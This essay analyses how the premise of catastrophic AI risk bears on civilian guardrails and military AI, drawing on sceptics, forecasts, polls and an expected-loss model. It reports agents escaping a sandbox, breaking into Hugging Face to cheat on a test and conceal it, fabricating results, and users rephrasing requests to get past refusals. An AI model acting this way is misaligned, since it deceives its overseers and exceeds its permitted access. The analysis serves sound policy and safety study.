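# Does accepting the premise of catastrophic AI risk change the case for guardrails and military AI policy?

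## What is the premise of catastrophic AI risk, and what are guardrails?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought. Since the early 2020s, the field has centred on general-purpose models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and other data and people use for writing, programming, research, planning and other tasks. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using tools and the internet.

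The premise of catastrophic AI risk is that AI is, or will soon be, a transformative technology that could cause a catastrophe. Sceptics reject this premise or think the evidence for it is too weak to guide policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity and the internet did. A guardrail is any limit on how people build or use AI, whether it is in the model itself, a contract, a law or a treaty. Governments, companies and armed forces have to decide which guardrails to adopt.

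A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or disruption on the scale of a society or more. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set a higher threshold of harm to about a tenth of the world's population. The most severe catastrophic risks are existential, which means they threaten humanity's survival or its control of its own future. Grey and Segerie include both extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. The distinction matters for policy because a society that survives a catastrophe can tighten the rules that failed, whereas nobody would be in a position to do so after an existential one.

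### Five claims inside the premise

The premise is easier to argue about in pieces. Someone who accepts it in full, and wants to act on it, holds that:

- AI will be transformative;
- it could cause a catastrophe;
- this could happen soon;
- keeping very capable systems under control is a hard technical problem;
- policy can reduce the danger.

People combine these claims in different ways. A person can expect AI to transform the world without threatening to end it, as electricity did. A person can also think a catastrophe is possible but decades away. Someone who worries only about terrorists needs no view on the control problem, since a perfectly obedient model would be useful to a terrorist. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody could keep a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) safe permanently. If he is right, policy can do little except prevent anyone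 from building one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for US policymakers, describes how three broad camps would treat AI-assisted hacking. People who see AI as mostly hype would call the worry overrated. Those who see it as a normal technology would expect defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence would fear attacks beyond human control in the near future, and would want a revolutionary kind of regulation.

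Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in about 7,500 pairs with contradictory conclusions. On average, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes (what leads to what), 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. In one pair, Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether the world could recover from a bad failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the method captures only the reasons they gave in public. Even so, the finding is a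 good reason to break the premise into its component claims, because new evidence can shift a forecast or a causal belief far more easily than it can shift a value.

Modern AI models are harder to control than ordinary software because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers reward some outputs during training, and the behaviour develops from that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large team of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward may be a poor measure of what developers want. In one experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing the people who rated their answers, but no better at being correct. Second, a model may learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the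 coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both failures were harmless, but the worry is that the same gap between what developers intend and what a model learns would be dangerous in a system that can plan, run code and hide its activity.

Bengio told an interviewer in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the ball was "in policymakers' hands". His team's report makes no recommendations, but it describes a dilemma that anyone holding this claim faces. Rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if governments wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first.

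### Three routes to catastrophe

Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool, and the standard example is a biological weapon. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a toxic chemical in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Citing that attack, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI could give a similar group the skills to make a pathogen, which would keep spreading after its release. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it favored toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The system produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours.

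Turning a list of candidates into a weapon takes much more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to judge how much material obstacles, as opposed to missing knowledge, still hold attackers back. But several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 expert consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which warned that frontier models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

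An accident is harm that no person intended and no AI system pursued. Suppose a utility lets an AI agent balance its electricity grid, and the agent misreads a faulty sensor and cuts off a city's power in midwinter. The blackout would be a local disaster, and would become a catastrophe only through a chain of failures across neighbouring grids, hospitals and payment systems. Grey and Segerie therefore treat accidents as an amplifier, which makes other risks more likely and more severe, while the Federation of American Scientists lists accidents as a separate type of risk.

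Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intent and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The nearest real example dates from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were working to cheat on the evaluation and conceal it, a goal nobody had given them.

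A scientific panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly made this incident the subject of its first brief. The brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes such a case from an ordinary error. Greater competence improves a system that answers wrongly through ignorance or confusion, but it can make things worse when a system competently pursues a goal that its users don't share.

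The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that could together cause people to lose control of an AI system: the system has a goal its operators did not intend, it is able to act on that goal, and its environment allows it to. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, noted that all three had come together outside a laboratory in this incident. The panel's most immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. People did halt the agents, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control. That report, published in February, judged current systems incapable of posing such a risk. That judgement looks less secure after the summer, but the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the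 uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

Some dangers don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Grey and Segerie describe systemic risks, such as extreme concentration of power or mass unemployment, that could arise without a malicious user or a misbehaving AI system.

### Four kinds of guardrail

Some guardrails are built by the model's developer, who trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds filters and monitoring. These guardrails can block a request as it is made, which no law can do, but users can sometimes get around them by rephrasing the request or breaking it into small steps. They are easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall after release.

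A guardrail in a contract is the customer's promise not to use the service in ways the supplier forbids. If the customer breaks that promise, the supplier can end the service. The clause binds only the two parties, and a customer who dislikes it can look for another supplier. The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon is about such clauses.

Laws bind everyone in a jurisdiction, regardless of what commitments they have signed, but in early 2026 there were still few laws for frontier models. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, describing how they would manage risks as their models improved. These frameworks were mostly voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal duties.

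A treaty binds states and can address what other countries do, which national law cannot. Governments often agree only to something weaker, such as a declaration, which creates no treaty obligations. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", dpa-AFX reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a further call for an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

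The same rule can appear in several of these places. For example, a ban on helping people make biological weapons could be a trained refusal, a term of service, a criminal offence and a treaty commitment.

### Five kinds of military AI

The term "military AI" is too broad for most arguments about it because it covers both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This distinction is clear on paper, but an officer with seconds to approve each item on a list may add very little to the decision. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a human in the loop matters only if that person can exercise judgement. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reported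 a March 2026 poll in which a slight majority of Americans opposed military use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Using AI to select targets could describe either kind of system.

Cyber operations attack or defend computer networks. AI already finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Nuclear command covers the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a strike. AI could be used in many parts of it, from reading radar data to advising a president.

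States also pursue frontier models for strategic advantage. They want the most capable general-purpose AI, rather than a particular weapon, before their rivals have it, because it may bring an economic, scientific and military lead.

The UN panel's remit covers only the non-military domain, so its reports on risk leave all five of these uses aside.

### Who accepts the premise?

The best-known declaration of belief in catastrophic AI risk is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run competing laboratories. The sentence sets no date and proposes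 no measures, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a group that tries to predict the course of AI. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

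These forecasts have shifted considerably. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster had seen only an even chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* covered an update from the end of 2025 in which the same group pushed superintelligence back to 2034. People who share the group's fears also dispute its dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come that early. "Soon" is therefore the least stable of the five claims, though a chance somewhat under 50% is still very large for such an event.

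The worry is also common among non-specialists. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can worry about something they think is unlikely, but a Politico poll from the same month, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), asked about the size of the risk: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about misuse than loss of control, with 52% choosing people using AI to harm humanity as the greater worry and 33% choosing autonomous agents.

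In the same survey, 91% of respondents called it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, while 25% had little or no concern about human survival. At least 16% of respondents must therefore belong to both groups, which means that well over half of the unconcerned want guardrails. Conversely, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, yet very few want to stop AI altogether, and most think the United States must develop it faster than China. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecasts that the whole industry should pause, and that an international agreement should follow.

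Whether the premise is true depends on the machines, the people who use them and the pace of research. Accepting it does not settle which policies should follow, because that also depends on what rivals would do during a pause, whom one trusts with powerful AI, and what would be lost by delaying.

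## Why do sceptics reject the premise?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a series of posts about both companies. He wrote that AI insiders believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the ...". Within days his warning had more than 150 million views, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave one of the mildest sceptical responses. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as calling Coxon's account plausible overall, but exaggerated about what AI is likely to do "anytime soon". Marcus denies only that a catastrophe is near. Other sceptics deny that AI is especially hard to control, that the danger calls for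 new limits, or that "AI" names a single technology.

### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They begin with the speed of change. A new AI method changes little until somebody turns it into a product, people start using the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Similarly, factory owners who switched to electricity gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line. The benefits took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics.

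Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are costly. Their example is a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data in effect contained the answer. Learning by practice is also slower in the physical world. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed.

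Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without a scientific breakthrough. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will become powerful whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may grow indefinitely, but think people can stop a capable system from gaining power. An operator can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, give it access only to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that halt it at preset limits. Companies have a business motive to do this, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially useful. For example, among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit.

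All of this depends on AI never becoming vastly better than people who have AI tools of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, it could prove them wrong.

They make a large exception by leaving military AI out of the analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the harm from an unsafe power station falls mainly on the country that built it. A defence ministry therefore can't rely on their conclusion that ordinary incentives will keep AI safe.

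### The asteroid and the nuclear war

Misaligned AI acts against the intent of its developer or user. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they cover, a word they use in a precise sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and research could show whether it is. An asteroid called YR4 posed this kind of risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, so the true chance was either 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to move that estimate to 0% or 100%, because the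 outcome depends on crises and decisions that haven't happened yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk may be zero because of how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They ask why anyone would have given such a system so much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A system could also behave well during testing and badly later, and they accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard this as an important engineering problem that AI can help solve by detecting deception.

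The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it first appears. A 2% chance of an impact was reason enough to keep measuring, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy. But the danger from AI, unlike YR4's path, depends partly on what companies decide to build, how they train it and what they connect it to. Those are future choices, as in the nuclear case, so some of the uncertainty may remain however much research anyone does.

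Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has comparable records or models for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* raises the same objection to laboratory employees' estimates that the risk of extinction is 10% or higher. If the risk can't be estimated, however, nobody can show that it is low.

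### Fear as the obstacle

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon's posts at a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September 2026. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions that AI would put 40% of Americans out of work or destroy humanity. He linked these predictions to fear of data centres and of change, and described Coxon's post as "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal reported him saying that the free market could reduce the potential harms, along with collaboration across the industry and engagement with the government. He also said the Defense Department needed to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

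Michael rejects the idea that AI's danger justifies new restrictions, but he didn't argue that AI is weak. He leads the Pentagon's effort to adopt AI faster, which would make little sense if he thought it was mostly hype. Many people in the industry share his view on restrictions. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that AI companies have largely lobbied against regulation, and that Anthropic's support for some government involvement has set it against much of Silicon Valley.

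The impatience is reasonable in that a viral post is a poor basis for rules on military purchasing, and an army that turns down useful software out of fear may leave its soldiers worse off. But Michael did not give enough support for his faith in the market. A company loses business over unsafe products when its own customers suffer and can tell who is to blame. The victim of the summer's best-known AI incident was Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also put some trust in market incentives, list steamboats, mining and meatpacking among the industries in which companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

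### Extinction as a sales pitch

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the first step of the premise, the claim that AI will be transformative, because it assumes that AI is one thing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a proposal for a summer project in 1956, as a label that would cover their varied interests and appeal to a funder. People now apply it to systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and generate text. Bender says these are separate, purpose-built systems, and that putting them under one name creates the illusion of a machine that can learn flexibly.

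Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. They compare chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and say the systems neither understand text nor reason.

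*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) restated the sceptics' case a week after Michael's speech. It quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes people who fear AI and people who promote it as "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that its development is inevitable and that it will be powerful. The book calls the evidence for the feared scenarios thin or even nonexistent.

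Other critics point to a financial motive for the warnings. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) likewise treats the warnings as an advertisement for the technology's power.

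The warnings may not help sales. Big Technology points out that the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses, just when the laboratories need fast growth to justify their valuations as they prepare to sell shares to the public. Coxon had also left the company whose product he was supposedly promoting, although a whistleblower can build a career on podcasts and book deals.

A motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the same kind of argument against the other side, suggesting that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. She may be right about its readers, but their reasons for liking the essay don't affect how fast hospitals adopt AI.

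The complaint about present harms doesn't depend on the complaint about capability. Someone arrested because of a faulty AI match suffers the same injustice whether or not a more advanced system could threaten humanity.

### Causes, forecasts and facts

The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues helps show where these arguments diverge. It traced disputes about existential risk mainly to disagreements over causes and forecasts. The study covered 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, separately extracted each guest's chain of premises, including unstated ones, and a third, from OpenAI, merged the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196 of them.

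The models counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the speakers resolved their others. How much guests talked about causes and forecasts doesn't fully explain why these dominated the roots. Current facts made up 39% of the premises, about twice their share of the roots, while forecasts made up 11% of the premises, less than half their share of the roots. Values also made up a smaller share of the roots than of the premises.

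Koçak and colleagues sum up the underlying question as one of design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour. Some add that AI lacks the drives that might lead it to harm anyone, because it is designed by people and does not evolve. Pessimists think AI can develop abilities and fail in ways that its makers do not foresee.

Narayanan and Kapoor fit this pattern well, because they forecast the pace of change and make the causal claim that unreliable systems will fail small tests before anyone gives them large responsibilities. Bender and Hanna fit it less well, because they dispute what AI systems can currently do, and even the definition of AI. Michael mainly disputes what the government should do. The podcast leans towards scientific and technological arguments, so the study may understate how much of the wider dispute is about facts,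 definitions and politics.

Even disagreements of this kind can be hard to resolve. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts on both sides spent months in structured discussion. The project found much the same causes of disagreement, and the experts' views converged very little.

### What the break-in at Hugging Face changed

The events of summer 2026 are the best test so far of several of these arguments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of problems about exploiting known flaws in popular software. Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* explains that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work, to measure their full ability. It had also placed the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only internet access was through a service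 that fetched small software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out. They worked out that Hugging Face held the answers to the test, uploaded a malicious dataset there, and used it to collect login details and reach internal servers.

This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to a Magic 8 Ball. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney recommend Eryk Salvaggio's article *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which they say "dispels the idea" that OpenAI's models escaped containment. Objecting to the language of escape is fair if it makes software sound as if it has human motives, or lets the company that ran the test avoid blame. But the choice of words doesn't change what the software did. How a model produces its output is also a poor guide to what it can do, and Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had warned in February against treating questions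 about AI's capabilities as settled because a model is, in the writer Cory Doctorow's phrase, "just a word guessing program".

The incident also weakens part of the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, and they expect dangerous behaviour to appear first in less critical settings. Here the harm came from an evaluation, which is supposed to be one of those settings. The Indian Express reported that the agents hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising. OpenAI had used an isolated environment with a single opening, in line with the principle of giving a system only the access it needs, but the agents got through it.

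Yet much of the episode looks like an ordinary engineering failure. The UN panel noted that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the company later tightened its controls and reported the flaws that the agents had found. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, called the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, while warning that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Narayanan and Kapoor never ruled out accidents, but their view would be harder to defend if agents kept defeating defences that companies had already strengthened after earlier failures.

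The agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set. Their behaviour is evidence that a system can pursue a task by means its operators never intended, but not that AI systems seek power for its own sake. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, nevertheless wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported. This is an informed person's impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident comes to a takeover.

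OpenAI set the terms of the investigation behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and restricted it to the week of the attack. The investigators had far too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's work but weren't confident they would have caught one. Narayanan and Kapoor count on AI to help detect deception. AI made this investigation possible, but the investigators could not fully trust it.

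The break-in was one of many reported incidents. METR had already documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some, agents escaped test environments, fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta revealed that its agents had hacked one. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares these reports to cockroaches, since one sighting usually means there are more. The reports make it unlikely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but working out how often agents misbehave would also require knowing how many runs passed without trouble.

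### Fast capability, slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation on 10 November. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress rely on. But they still think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of medicines, but a medicine still has to go through years of clinical trials.

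The 2025 essay had already argued that AI's impact would be slow however fast its methods advanced, so this isn't a reversal. But it does narrow the dispute, because someone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues can no longer answer worries about AI by saying that it isn't improving very fast.

Sceptics still doubt that AI can do every kind of work equally well. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that agents cannot yet run a research programme by themselves, but weaker evidence about what they will be able to do next year. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. The rejections are also compatible with METR's estimate that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's progress,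 because AI can do that without doing all of the research.

The evidence for slow adoption in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is older. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures show that many people can use AI without using it for much of their work, but models could do much less then. Some institutions have since moved quickly. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, which suggests that a famously cautious bureaucracy was already doing a substantial amount of such work. Mathematics is changing as well. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that AI is shutting down collaboration and information sharing in the field, according to Talking Points Memo.

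Slow adoption would protect people only from harms that depend on adoption. An AI system can't mismanage a hospital until the hospital installs it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't depend on wider adoption, and neither would a terrorist with a stolen model. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the best defences against such attacks are outside the model, in better computer security and in screening by suppliers of dangerous materials. But those defences also depend on institutions that change slowly, so the delays that hold back AI's benefits could hold back protection too.

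### Three sceptics, three policies

Sceptics reject different claims, so they ask governments for different things. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience, including early warning systems, transparency requirements, mandatory reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They think these measures would help no matter what AI turns out to be. They oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Bender and Hanna want policy to follow independent research on discrimination, policing, surveillance and labour, and to focus on not using the technology to hurt people. Michael wants companies to cooperate with the government and the armed forces to remain free to use AI for any lawful purpose.

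Sceptics who reject more of the premise do not necessarily want fewer guardrails. Bender and Hanna have a much lower opinion of AI's abilities than Michael does, but they would restrict its present uses much more.

Suppose a military intelligence agency wants software that identifies suspects in surveillance footage. Bender and Hanna would object that it could widen surveillance and misidentify people. Michael's standard would allow the software if its use was lawful. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not cover military AI.

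## Which civilian guardrails depend on the premise?

Nearly every sceptic wants some limits on AI, so rejecting the premise can't rule out all guardrails. One way to identify the ones it does rule out is to compare the burden a rule imposes with the harm it can be expected to prevent.

### The expected-loss argument

Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its chance of happening. Suppose a catastrophe would do society 1,000 units of harm, on any agreed measure. A government is considering a rule that makes developers pay for outside tests before releasing a frontier model. The rule does 2 units of harm through fees and delays, and it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth.

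If that chance is 10%, the rule lowers it to 9% and the expected loss falls from 100 units to 90, so the government spends 2 units to save 10. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is only 1 unit, so the government spends the same 2 units to save a tenth of a unit. The rule breaks even at a 2% chance. Two officials who agree about everything except the chance of a catastrophe could therefore disagree about the rule.

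Some rules are worth having even if an AI catastrophe is impossible. For example, a duty to report AI incidents would be justified if it cost 1 unit and saved 3 by helping hospitals and banks avoid failures that others have already had.

Other rules reduce one danger and increase another. Suppose that instead of requiring tests, the government issues licences that only a few companies can get. This also costs 2 units and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. But it raises by one percentage point the chance that those companies, or the officials who license them, gain power that nobody can check. If the harm from that would be 500 units, the licences add 5 units of expected loss, so they are worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 7%.

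The net gain from each rule, in units, is as follows:

| Chance of catastrophe | Outside testing | Incident reporting | Restrictive licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1.9 | +2 | −6.9 |
| 5% | +3 | +2 | −2 |
| 10% | +8 | +2 | +3 |

Someone who puts the chance at 5% takes the danger very seriously, and still has good reason to support testing and oppose the licences.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the harm from the catastrophe were 10,000 units, the testing rule would be justified at any chance of catastrophe above 0.2%. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every future life. On that view, nearly any chance of extinction would justify nearly any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

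### Where would the probability come from?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on this kind of calculation. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, deducing the probability from a reliable model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

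Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as comparisons for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists have a good model of asteroid strikes because they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out from them how often large ones occur. The models for AI rest on much shakier assumptions, such as how many computations a human brain performs, and they don't address loss of control.

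That leaves judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasting specialists spent months estimating existential risks and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. If extinction were the catastrophe in the example above, the testing rule would pass on the AI experts' figure and fail on the forecasting specialists'.

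A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their forecasts of such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet the two differ on only about 1% of their forecasts, and only slightly, so under a common logarithmic scoring rule their average scores differ by about 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. Chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

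Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear it may be more drawn to forecasting.

A government that declines to estimate the chance of catastrophe still has to decide on the testing rule in the example, and if it turns the rule down, it is acting as if that chance were below 2%. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay when the newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make the risk worse.

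Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defended numerical forecasts in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), partly because others can use them to check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also see value in forecasting milestones such as test scores and economic effects. But they don't think skill at such forecasts carries over to predicting extinction, just as skill at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible on the date of an alien landing.

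They answer objections like Englander's by placing the burden of proof on campaigners, who cite high estimates to justify limits on freedom and so must defend those estimates. Because this argument appeals to liberty, it is only as strong as the case for putting liberty first.

### Freedom and error

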